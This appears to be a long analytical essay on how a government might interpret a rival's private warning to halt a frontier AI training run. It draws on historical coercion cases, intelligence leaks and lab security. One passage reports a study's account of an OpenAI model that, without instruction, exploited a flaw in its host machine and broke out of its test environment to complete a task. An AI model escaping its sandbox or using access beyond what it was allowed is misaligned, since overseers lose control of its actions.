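| Sender had the smaller military budget | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Only the sender had nuclear weapons | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| Sender had no such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| Sender mobilised troops or staged manoeuvres | 81 of 162 (50%) |
| Sender did neither | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |

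Surprisingly, stronger states did worse. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes this to the reputation a target loses when it gives in. A state that yields once may invite further demands, so it has a reason to resist even a threat it believes. The sender could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that powerful states tend to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, and so offer too little. He illustrates the argument with the 1939 crisis, in which Finland refused the demands of a far stronger Soviet Union and the Soviets invaded.

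Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, instead argues that coercion often fails because targets fear that the sender will punish them even if they comply. On both accounts, a rival that refuses to comply with a warning about AI may have believed the threat and still thought that giving in would be worse, so its refusal does not prove that it thought the threat was a bluff.

The last two rows of the table are discouraging for an envoy with no military movements to back up the message. But states that mean their threats are probably more likely to mobilise, so the manoeuvres may not have caused the difference. Sechser presents these as simple comparisons that leave out other influences. His data also contain few cases like the one the adviser faces. Because some episodes had more than one sender, there are 242 pairs of sender and target, and both were major powers in only 20 of them. A hint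 about covert sabotage would not qualify for the dataset, because he counted only explicit demands backed by military force.

Sechser did include a private threat that Robert Kennedy, the American attorney general, made to the Soviet ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It qualified because the Soviets clearly believed that Kennedy was speaking for his brother, the president. In 1950, China had sent the United States a warning through a messenger whom Washington trusted much less.

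### Zhou Enlai's warning in October 1950

North Korea had invaded South Korea in June 1950, and by late September an American-led United Nations force had driven the North's army back towards the 38th parallel, which divided the two countries. China did not want American troops on its border. It had no reliable way to talk to Washington, so its premier and foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, during the night of 2–3 October.

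In the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou says that if American troops cross the 38th parallel, China cannot sit by and will *guan*, a Chinese verb whose meaning ranges from taking an interest in something to taking charge of it. He also asks for an immediate end to the fighting, the withdrawal of foreign troops and a settlement through the United Nations. When Panikkar replies that the Americans might cross within twelve hours and that India would need about eighteen to do anything useful with the message, Zhou answers that this is the Americans' problem.

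The message became clearer on its way to Washington. *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb 1950), a telegram of 5 October, told American embassies that China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Vague wording is therefore a poor explanation for what happened next.

*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) uses American archives to reconstruct how officials reacted to the warning. The ambassador in Moscow, Alan Kirk, called it a "ploy". James Wilkinson, the consul general in Hong Kong, thought that China wanted to look like the champion of Asian nationalism. Dean Rusk, a senior State Department official, and to a lesser degree Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, regarded the warnings as little more than blackmail. U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on north-east Asia at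 the department, thought that Zhou was probably bluffing but wanted to send only South Korean troops north in case he was not. The department's Office of Chinese Affairs was the most worried and wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff".

The officials who doubted Zhou had some reasonable grounds. Many distrusted Panikkar, whose reports seemed to contradict each other. According to an Army history published by DVIDS, the American military's media service, he had reported on 25 September that China would probably not intervene. Four days later, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (1950) passed on a British account in which Panikkar described strong support for intervention among Chinese leaders. Panikkar later said that the Chinese had changed their tone after the Americans took Seoul. Officials in Washington could easily have mistaken a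 real change in Beijing's position for unreliable reporting by Panikkar.

China's leaders had not settled the matter either. In a reply to Stalin that reached Moscow on 3 October, Mao Zedong wrote that China had planned to send several divisions if the enemy crossed the parallel, but had since reconsidered (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1950). Within hours of Zhou's warning, his government was hesitating to carry it out. An American with a perfect source in Beijing might have concluded that Zhou was bluffing, but Chinese troops entered Korea later that month.

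The warning also came late. On 27 September President Truman had already authorised General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations force, to cross the parallel, and South Korean troops crossed on 1 October. Acheson thought a Chinese attack would be "sheer madness", and he believed Washington had already assured Beijing that it meant no harm. In Ovodenko's account, the warnings made Truman and Acheson more worried, but not enough to change a policy they had committed to. A lab that hears from the envoy after it has bought the chips and started training could likewise become more worried but continue with its project.

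American analysts had evidence besides Zhou's message. The CIA's *Report of Indications of Soviet-Communist Intentions* (1950), from 4 October, listed the message alongside signs that more Chinese troops were moving to Manchuria, next to Korea. Even so, a CIA estimate from later that month, reproduced by Teaching American History, judged full-scale intervention "not probable in 1950", partly because the best time for it had passed. Opinion in Hong Kong barely changed even after American troops crossed the parallel and China repeated its warning in public, as Wilkinson reported on 13 October in *The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State* (1950).

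Even after four Chinese armies attacked on 25 October 1950 (Vanderpool, *COMINT and the PRC Intervention in the Korean War*), some Americans had not ruled out a bluff. In a draft dated 7 November, *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea*, the State Department planner Davies (1950) considered the possibility that the intervention was a token show of force, and therefore "essentially a bluff".

About three weeks passed between the warning and the attack, and the CIA's analysts took the delay as a reason to doubt the warning. An adviser might make the same mistake if the envoy's deadline passed without incident. The sender might have been bluffing, but it might also still be debating internally or preparing its sabotage.

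Korea is a famous case because the warning came true, so it is not representative of warnings in general. Historians have less reason to study threats that governments ignored without consequences, and Delaney's remark about final warnings suggests there were many of them. The case does show that a warning can still be real after a record of empty ones.

### The American warning before the Crocus attack

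In early March 2024 the American embassy in Moscow warned Americans that terrorists might be about to attack the city. On 19 March Vladimir Putin told the board of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that such statements were "blatant blackmail" meant to "intimidate and destabilise" Russian society (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2024). Three days later gunmen attacked the Crocus concert hall near Moscow, killing at least 144 people and injuring 551, according to *Russia Shifts Counter Terrorism into War Propaganda* (Kozioł, 2024). A branch of Islamic State claimed responsibility.

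This case differs from the private warnings discussed here because the embassy's notice was public and the United States made no demands or threats. American intelligence had also warned the Russian authorities, as Kozioł notes, but about an attack by somebody else. Washington had less to gain from a false alarm than a government that wants a competitor to stop work. Putin still presented the statements as a hostile manoeuvre. A government that asks a rival to give up its best AI project should therefore expect at least as much suspicion.

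The suspicion continued after the attack. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Russian authorities kept blaming Ukraine and "Western forces", even though Islamic State had claimed responsibility. Iranian intelligence had also warned Russia, according to Kozioł, and its warning is harder to explain as a Western plot.

Putin's public remarks are weak evidence of what his services believed. In the same speech he ordered them to step up their work against terrorism, as Interfax reported in *Putin orders Russian security services step up counter-terrorism operations*. He was at war with a country that the United States was arming, so he had obvious reasons not to thank Washington publicly. Robert Dover, who studies intelligence at the University of Hull, told The Conversation that hostile services may share information about Islamist terrorism partly because it gives them a back-channel for other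 matters, away from the usual public performance. The Russians may have taken the American information more seriously in private than Putin did in public, though they did not prevent the attack.

### Beijing's reaction to calls for a slowdown in 2026

The closest public parallel for AI comes from 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development around the world, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and that the United States should keep its restrictions on selling China the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

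Beijing concentrated on the second half. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* reports that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of measures to contain China. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". This is the suspicion that a warning from the side that is ahead is a ruse, and Chinese readers of the essay had good reason for it, since Amodei openly wanted the United States to keep its lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the most powerful chips.

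That same weekend, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay of his own about the dangers of AI. Rao reported that he named six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Much of his concern was about AI in the hands of "hostile forces", and he accused certain countries of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the essay accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi Jinping's government (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*).

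If the official is right, Beijing both feared advanced AI and distrusted a call to slow it down. Someone can believe that a technology is dangerous and that a rival is using the danger as an excuse. An envoy who spent an hour trying to convince Chinese officials that recursion was risky might therefore find that they already agreed, and still thought the Americans were trying to keep them behind.

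American leaders were similarly suspicious of China. Trump called the campaign against AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". The Los Angeles Times reported that senior American officials doubted whether anyone could verify or enforce an agreement with Beijing. Such doubts make it easier to suspect a ruse, because the sender of a warning could promise to stop its own project and then continue in secret.

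These public exchanges show which suspicions come to mind first, but they are only indirect evidence of how either government would treat a private warning. Amodei runs a company and wasn't threatening anyone. The *Global Times* and the foreign ministry were addressing Chinese citizens and other governments as well as Americans. The two leaders were also due to meet later that month, which gave both sides a reason to sound tough.

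China specialists also disagree about what the private fears would lead to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China has become more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security accepts that the Communist Party would hate to lose control of an AI, but calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want to negotiate about it, particularly from a position of perceived weakness. An American envoy could avoid some of the trouble by not talking about staying ahead, but the Chinese officials would still know about the chip restrictions.

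## Reading the warning as proof of spying

An adviser who doubts both the threat and the motive still has to explain how the envoy knew a date from the lab's internal schedule. Either someone told the envoy's government the date, or that government read the schedule itself. The adviser's own people can check this part of the message, so they may spend more time on the leak than on the demand.

### What a sender gives away

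Quoting the schedule more precisely makes the envoy's warning harder to dismiss, but it also makes the leak easier to find. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this sort of choice a disclosure dilemma. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they studied governments that wanted to expose another state's nuclear violations without revealing how they had found out. They use the term "adaptation cost" for the harm that follows when others change their behaviour in response to a disclosure.

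How much a warning damages the sender's intelligence gathering depends on the source of the information. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, note that a target may change its communication channels if it learns of an intercepted phone call. If the information came from a person, the target may imprison or kill them. A satellite photograph shows the target that someone is watching the site. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, an internal American memo contained the complaint that the Soviets would "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

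Agencies sometimes scrub intelligence, removing the sensitive details and sharing only their conclusions. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails, because the sender has an obvious stake in the matter and the missing details might have overcome the listener's distrust. They suggest giving the evidence to an international body that can check it in confidence and announce its findings. That helps when a government wants to convince the rest of the world. But the envoy has to convince the government whose lab the sender is spying on, so any persuasive evidence goes straight to the people who can act on it.

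States face the same choice about whether to reveal secret military capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that states are more likely to signal a capability if it could be duplicated and if the rival may struggle to counter it.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives an example of each extreme. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. The interception capability was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. By contrast, East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet command of nuclear forces. It exploited weaknesses that the Soviets could probably have fixed fairly easily, so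 the Americans had good reason to keep it secret.

### Vernon Walters and President Zia

In July 1982, the Reagan administration had new intelligence about Pakistan's nuclear programme. It sent General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to meet secretly with Pakistan's president, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Walters had to deliver an accusation with the sensitive details removed.

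In *My First Meeting with President Zia*, Walters (1982) recalls telling Zia that the United States had "incontrovertible" intelligence that Pakistanis, or people claiming to represent Pakistan, had passed designs for nuclear weapon components to purchasing agents in several countries. He did not want to debate the evidence. He said that American law required the administration to tell Congress, and that a weapons programme would destroy any chance of Congress approving a multi-billion-dollar aid package. He also offered Zia the excuse that zealous subordinates might have acted without permission.

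Zia accepted that Reagan considered the evidence incontrovertible, but gave his word as a soldier that Pakistan would not develop a nuclear weapon. Walters commented that Zia either did not know or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met".

Zia's advisers then joined them, and the finance minister, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, asked how Pakistan could be sure the evidence was so good. Walters answered that it came from several sources and several countries. Ishaq Khan doubted this made it any better, and said the accused surely had a right to see some of it. Walters could only reply that he knew from his old job what American intelligence could do, and that the president would not have sent him if there were any doubt. The request was reasonable, but Walters could not tell from it whether Pakistan was guilty, because a government would want to see the evidence either to refute it if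 innocent or to find the leak if guilty.

The two men met again the next day. According to the summary of US Embassy Pakistan's *My Final Meeting with President Zia* (1982), Zia acknowledged the American evidence in conversation but refused to do so in writing. In a letter to Reagan he called the intelligence a "total fabrication", probably to save face. So a formal reply to a warning may not reflect what the recipient believes.

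By the time Walters went back in October, the Americans had found a link between the Pakistani programme and Chinese technology, and he warned that American aid was in "grave jeopardy", as US Embassy Pakistan's *Pakistan Nuclear Issue* (1982) records. In December Reagan told Zia in person that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology, violate international safeguards or reprocess nuclear fuel outside them, according to the National Security Archive.

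American officials concluded that Zia had lied, but they needed to send aid through Pakistan to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army. The National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* describes intelligence about further Pakistani nuclear advances and says the Afghan war still had priority. If Zia concluded in 1982 that the Americans had good sources but that their threat was weak, he was roughly right.

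### The Soviet denial in 1990

Britain and the United States had less need than Walters to protect their sources when they confronted Moscow about biological weapons in 1990. Their main source, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain in October 1989. He had run one of the leading institutes in the Soviet programme, which broke a 1972 treaty and was hidden inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Moscow knew he had gone and could work out what he was able to reveal, so the two governments disclosed little about their sources by repeating it.

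*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet papers to show how the Soviet government reacted to a formal protest. Officials in Moscow were arguing about what to disclose before the protest arrived. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down.

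On 14 May the British and American ambassadors privately delivered a joint protest, saying they had information about a large, secret biological weapons programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a letter about it. Gorbachev had asked for this account, but Hoffman calls it very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their president as well as to the world.

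A few days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, handed the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the subject while they were driving to a monastery. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. In late July officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft his formal reply, which included the sentence "We have no biological weapons". According to Hoffman, Shevardnadze knew about the concealment.

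After a long negotiation, British and American experts visited the complex in January 1991, eight months after the protest. They left more suspicious than before. Russia conceded more after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in September 1992 Russia certified that it had stopped offensive research and agreed to unlimited access to non-military biological sites. British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1999).

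Better evidence therefore got inspectors admitted, but it did not bring a prompt confession. Neither Walters nor the ambassadors threatened an attack, so these cases show more about how governments respond to accusations than to threats of force.

The adviser would naturally ask the lab whether the envoy's story was true, but Zaikov's letter suggests that the answer might be unreliable. The lab's managers know far more about the project than the adviser does, and they have reasons to play down anything alarming. The foreign envoy could be the first person to tell the adviser something true about the lab.

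### Three details the envoy might cite

Suppose the envoy backs up the demand with just one detail about the lab.

The warning could mention a new data centre, which any government with satellites could have seen, as could a journalist who bought commercial images. The lab would learn that someone was watching the site, which it had probably assumed. Investigators would have little to do beyond checking what was visible from above. The lab could not easily hide the building either. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. The sender loses almost nothing by mentioning the data centre, but also proves very little, because satellite images can show that a lab has a lot of computing equipment but not what the equipment is computing.

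The date of an internal training run is more revealing. The lab's staff could have known it, as could anyone able to read their email, suppliers who had to be ready on the day, and any officials the lab had briefed. The adviser's own office might have known too. Investigators would ask who knew the date and which version of it had leaked. If the lab had moved the start from the 9th to the 16th and the envoy cited the 9th, the source had probably lost access before the change or never heard about it.

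The lab would be most alarmed if the warning mentioned an unpublished method. Suppose the lab has found a new way for models to design their own training exercises. Perhaps twenty-five people understand it, and some others can read the code. Investigators would look at who had opened the relevant files and who had recently left the company. They would also have to consider that there was no leak, because the sender's researchers might have had the same idea and guessed that a competitor was using it. If the method did leak, the sender can probably use it too. The adviser might then suspect that the sender had stolen the method and wanted a pause to catch up.

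Combining details makes the warning more convincing but also makes the source easier to find. If 40 people knew the date, 25 knew the method and only six knew both, a warning that cites the date and the method must have come from one of those six, assuming it had a single source. If one person leaked the date and another leaked the method, the lab could investigate all six and find nothing.

Green and Long's argument suggests that the envoy should cite something the sender could have learned in several ways, or could learn again if the lab closed one route. Holmes (2020), reviewing their work in *Article Review 145*, adds that a state can show what it can do while hiding the technical details. An envoy could similarly describe the lab's plans in general terms, so that nobody could match the wording to a particular document. But the vaguer the envoy is, the more the adviser will react like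 Ishaq Khan and ask to see the evidence.

### The hunt for the source

Once the lab believes it has a spy, it will probably restrict who can see its schedules and code, separate its networks and question its staff. Some of these measures would be sensible even without a warning. But they also slow the research, and suspicion could easily fall on employees who were born in the sender's country.

Searching for the source by country of birth would work poorly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people could have leaked the date and exactly one did. Suppose 100 of them were born in the sender's country, and each of those is ten times as likely to be the source as each of the other 900. The chance that the source is among the 100 is then about 53% (1,000 out of 1,900). If the lab removed all 100, it would lose at least 99 innocent colleagues and still have about a 47% chance of keeping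 the spy. Records of who had the date would be far more useful, and the source may be a compromised computer rather than a person.

General screening has a similar problem. A test that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 50 innocent people out of the 1,000. Anyone it flagged would have less than a 2% chance of being the source.

Tighter secrecy can also make it harder for the receiver to decide what to do about the warning. Green and Long describe how the American government protects sensitive military programmes by giving only a few people access to each one. Very few officials know about all the programmes, and those who do are senior and busy. In some war games, participants have to trust that certain secret weapons exist and will work. If the lab and the government divided their information in the same way, the person assessing the threat might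 not know what the training run was for, and the lab's engineers might not know that anyone had threatened it.

### How secure the labs are

The adviser would be less surprised by a leak if the lab was known to have weak security. In April 2025 TIME reported on a study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI and security. They spent a year on the study. They and former special forces personnel who specialised in cyberespionage visited a large American technology company's data centre.

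The two brothers concluded that neither the labs nor existing data centres could stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They had heard of one attack in which intruders stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. A former OpenAI researcher also told them about two weaknesses that would allow such theft. Someone had reported one of them on the company's internal chat system, but nobody addressed it for months.

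OpenAI answered that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current practices. The Harrises wrote that security at the leading labs had improved somewhat over the previous year, but they still thought it completely inadequate against a state. Outsiders can't check much of this, because the sources are anonymous and the public version leaves out the details. The findings date from early 2025, so the labs have had well over a year to fix the problems, though in July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still counted model theft among the threats to AI.

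Security probably differs between countries too. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), called security at Western labs "shockingly lax" and thought Chinese labs were probably much harder to infiltrate. If he is right, an American adviser who saw a leaked date in the warning could suppose that several governments had it, while a Chinese official who saw the same date would have more reason to think that the sender had sacrificed a rare source, and so to take the threat seriously.

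### False claims of access

A sender could also claim more access than it has. Its envoy might quote one genuine date, obtained from a careless supplier, and falsely add that the sender has been inside the lab's network for a year and has already tampered with the model. The date would not be evidence of either claim, but it would make both harder to dismiss.

The lab would find it difficult to rule out tampering. It could compare the model with older stored copies, but even if they matched, someone could have tampered with the model before the copies were made. If the engineers were still unsure, they might retrain the model from an earlier point or stop using it for important work. The warning would then have delayed the project even if the sender had never broken in.

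The lab's own experience might make the claim seem plausible. The Gladstone study cites a test in which an OpenAI model, without being told to, found a flaw in the machine it was running on and broke out of its test environment to complete its task. No foreign government was involved, but a lab that has seen its models behave unexpectedly could mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage, especially just after an envoy has told it to expect sabotage.

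Mixing true and false information has a partial precedent. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that American stealth aircraft were effective, while misleading it about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had developed a countermeasure. The precedent is only partial because the false details protected a real capability, whereas a bluffing envoy would be inventing one.

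A sender that lies about having access to a lab puts any real access it has at risk, because the frightened lab may search everything and find it. A sender with no access has less to lose, though the lie could still damage its reputation for honesty. The adviser should therefore treat a claim of tampering as unproven, even if the date is correct.

### How better security can blind the sender

If the hunt succeeds, the lab closes the leak and the sender loses its view of the project. The sender still fears the project but now knows less about it than when it sent the envoy, which makes it harder to tell whether the lab has stopped or started something worse. The lab's tighter security may also make the sender suspect that there is more to hide.

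Arnold thinks poor observability is a serious weakness of MAIM. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they may be poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much as a new data centre. He points to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 and cost much less than comparable American models. Research may also be spread over many sites, and a breakthrough could come before a rival understood the signs. A state might therefore attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud computing service, or miss a dangerous one. He adds that spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it, and that each side has strong incentives to respond with secrecy and disinformation.

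Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also say that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice. Their proposals include checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that it looks like escalation.

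Abandoning MAIM would not make rival projects easier to see, but a private warning can make them harder to see. If the sender proves its case with secret information, the lab has a reason to find and stop the leak. Inspections would avoid this problem because an inspector can report a violation without losing a hidden source. However, they require the receiving government's consent, and a government that has just found a spy in its best lab may be unwilling to admit foreign inspectors.

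A simple calculation with invented figures shows how losing a source affects the sender's judgement. Suppose the sender initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab has begun a recursion. A good source reports correctly 90% of the time, whether or not it has. The poorer source that remains after the leak hunt is right 60% of the time.

| What the sender hears | Chance of a recursion, good source | Chance of a recursion, poor source |
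|---|---|---|
| An alarming report | 69% | 27% |
| A reassuring report | 3% | 14% |

Now suppose the sender is frightened enough to attack if it thinks the chance of a recursion is above 10%. A reassuring report from the good source stops it. With the poor source, it attacks whatever the report, because even a reassuring one leaves a 14% chance of a recursion. In 100 such cases, 80 labs are not running a recursion. The sender would attack eight of them with the good source and all 80 with the poor one.

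A more cautious sender might attack only if the chance that a lab is running a recursion is above 50%. With the good source, it would attack 18 of the 20 labs that were running one. With the poor source, it would never attack, because no report could raise the chance above 27%. A lab that wanted to finish its project in secret might therefore welcome the sender having the poor source, if it could be sure that the sender was this cautious.

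Closing the leak leaves a lab with nothing to hide worse off, because the sender can no longer see its good behaviour. If the adviser thinks the sender is frightened rather than greedy, it may be worth closing the leak and then deliberately sharing some information with the sender, such as records of what the chips at the named site are doing. The lab's security staff would probably object, because they have just spent a month trying to stop that information getting out.

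## Reading the warning as a prelude to sabotage or strikes

The hunt for the source may show how the envoy's government learned the date, but not what that government plans to do. The envoy also named the site where the training is running, so the adviser has to consider that an attack may be coming. The best argument against expecting an attack is that the envoy gave a warning at all, because a government that has decided to attack usually benefits from surprise.

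### Why an attacker might warn first

This is why the worked example assumed that committed attackers rarely send warnings, so a warning lowered the chance of facing one from 10% to about 3%. But governments set on war have sometimes issued ultimatums first. In July 1914 most of Austria-Hungary's leading ministers wanted a war with Serbia, and they agreed on demands so harsh that they expected Serbia to refuse, with 48 hours to reply. Serbia accepted most of the demands, and Austria-Hungary declared war anyway. In March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. The next day his spokesman said that American troops would enter the country even if they left.

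Both governments were also addressing allies, neutral countries and their own citizens, who were more likely to support a war if the other side had refused a chance to avoid it. A 1907 Hague convention also gives its members a legal reason to issue an ultimatum, because it requires them to give explicit warning before they start hostilities and accepts an ultimatum as one form of warning.

A private warning is much less useful for this, because it can't impress the public unless the sender later publishes it. The adviser can look for signs that the sender plans to do so, such as a written text in careful legal language, copies sent to allies, or a demand that sounds moderate to outsiders but that the lab could not meet in time.

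Even a secret warning can help officials who want an attack win support within their own government. Some ministers may refuse to approve an attack until diplomacy has failed, so those officials can send an envoy with a demand that the rival will reject. The envoy may not know the demand's purpose and may sincerely believe that compliance would end the dispute.

### Trump's letter to Khamenei

In early March 2025 Trump announced that he had written to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. An Emirati official carried the letter to Tehran. Axios reported that it proposed a new nuclear agreement and gave Iran two months to reach one. Khamenei publicly dismissed the offer of talks as an attempt to deceive world opinion.

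Talks between the United States and Iran, mediated by Oman, began on 12 April. On 11 June the United States started withdrawing staff from its embassy in Baghdad and let military families leave several Gulf countries. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the sixth round of talks. Trump said he had given Iran 60 days and that the attack came on day 61. On 19 June the White House said he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attacks, and American bombers hit three Iranian nuclear sites about two days later.

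Trump counted from the first day of the talks. If the Iranians had counted from the day the letter arrived, they would have seen the deadline pass in mid-May without an attack and could easily have concluded that he was bluffing. An envoy who says "within a month" should therefore say when the month starts.

It is hard to tell which type of sender Trump was. He may have wanted an agreement and decided on force only when he didn't get one, which would make him a conditional attacker. But Israel struck first, and it may have wanted to attack regardless of what the talks produced. A receiver therefore has to consider what the sender's allies would do, as well as the sender.

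The events of 2026 make negotiations look even less reassuring. American and Iranian negotiators met again in February, and at the end of that month the United States began another campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury. For the second time in nine months, Iran had come under attack while it was negotiating. Other governments may now be less willing to believe an American envoy who says there is still time to talk.

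### The Syrian reactor in 2007

In 2007 Israel and the United States disagreed about whether to warn Syria before attacking it. That spring Israel showed the Bush administration photographs of a nearly finished nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert, built with North Korean help. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had little evidence of the rest of a weapons programme. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force, in which the two countries would expose the reactor and demand that Syria shut it down and dismantle it.

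Olmert disagreed. If the reactor were exposed, Syria would know that it had been discovered. The Israelis also worried that the reactor would soon start operating, and that bombing it then could spread radioactive material. Israeli aircraft destroyed it without warning on the night of 5–6 September.

Israel then said nothing official about the raid for more than ten years. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor, which made it easier for its president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. A private warning can let a government give way without humiliation, and Israel got a similar benefit by staying quiet after the attack.

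If the Israelis had followed Bush's plan, Syria would have received a demand from a government that preferred diplomacy, and might reasonably have felt safer. The danger came from Israel, which sent no message. An adviser who has just heard from one worried state should also consider others that are equally worried but have kept quiet.

### What the adviser can look for

The adviser can learn most from a deadline by comparing it with the time that compliance would take. Engineers can halt a training run quickly, but a government may need weeks to find out what the lab is doing, confirm its own legal power to intervene, and overrule the owners. A month is tight but possible. If the envoy had offered three days, the sender might have wanted a refusal, or it might have thought that the lab was three days from a recursion. A deadline also doesn't guarantee safety until it expires, as the White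 House's "two weeks" showed.

Military movements help somewhat in telling whether the sender is bluffing. They help much less in telling whether it would attack even after the lab stopped, because a sender that would attack only if the lab continued also has to get its forces ready. The adviser might learn more by watching what those forces do after a partial concession. If the lab pauses for a week and the ships keep coming, the sender may attack even if the lab stops completely.

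Evacuating citizens is expensive and alarming, so a bluffer would probably rather avoid it. The American departures from Baghdad came two days before the Israeli attack. But a sender may tell its people to leave because it fears how the receiver will react to the warning. Evacuation is also a poor indicator of covert sabotage, which needn't endanger anyone nearby. The United States and China have so many students and business people in each other's countries that neither could bring them home discreetly, so either might leave them there if it wanted to surprise the other.

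The envoy's willingness to negotiate may be the best guide to whether compliance would help. A sender that would attack only if the project continues needs to recognise compliance, so its envoy should be able to explain what counts as stopping and how the sender would check. A sender already committed to attacking has little use for these details and may answer each concession with a new demand. The adviser can test this by asking what the sender would do in return for a small, verifiable step. A patient attacker could also negotiate constructively, so a good answer is only moderate evidence that compliance would help.

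### Surprise matters more for sabotage than for strikes

Engineers can quickly copy a model's files and researchers can fly elsewhere, but nobody can move a large data centre in a month. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes such sites as often physically vulnerable. A warned lab can do a lot about covert disruption by searching for intruders, checking its work and storing clean copies elsewhere. It depends on its government for protection against missiles, and the government can bring in air defences but can't hide the building.

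Invented figures can illustrate how this affects the decision to warn. Suppose covert sabotage would stop the training run 60% of the time without a warning but only 20% of the time with one, while a strike would stop it 80% of the time without a warning and 75% with one. If the sender cares only about stopping the run and attacks whenever the lab refuses, a sender planning sabotage should warn only if the lab is at least 50% likely to comply. For a sender planning a strike, the threshold is 20%. The sender planning a strike also has more reason to want compliance, because a strike could start a war.

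A warning also makes sabotage harder to deny. If the training run fails for no obvious reason a week after the visit, the adviser will blame the envoy's government, perhaps wrongly. A government that wanted the lab to blame ordinary faults would not have sent a warning. So if the adviser believes the sender will act, the warning should shift some of the adviser's suspicion from secret sabotage to an open attack.

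A warning shouldn't shift all of the rival's suspicion from sabotage to strikes. Some senders misjudge how well a lab can defend itself, and others may warn because the lab has already found their intruders and they have no surprise left to lose. Surprise also has some value in a strike on a fixed target. Israel chose not to warn Syria before bombing its reactor, since Syria could have strengthened its air defences or brought the reactor into operation.

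A strike on a fixed site may also miss the most important things in it. In the days before the American attack on Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant, satellite photographs showed trucks near its entrances. Afterwards, international inspectors could not confirm where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. A warned lab could save its model more easily, by copying the file to other places. It would still lose the chips, which might delay training a successor for a long time.

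Iran's response to Operation Epic Fury showed that data centres are no longer off limits in war. On 1 March 2026, its drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Gulf. According to Brookings, the attacks caused structural damage and cut power, and the fire suppression systems added water damage. The Conversation described this as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime, though it was less sure that the strike on the Bahrain facility was deliberate. Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the facility for supporting American forces.

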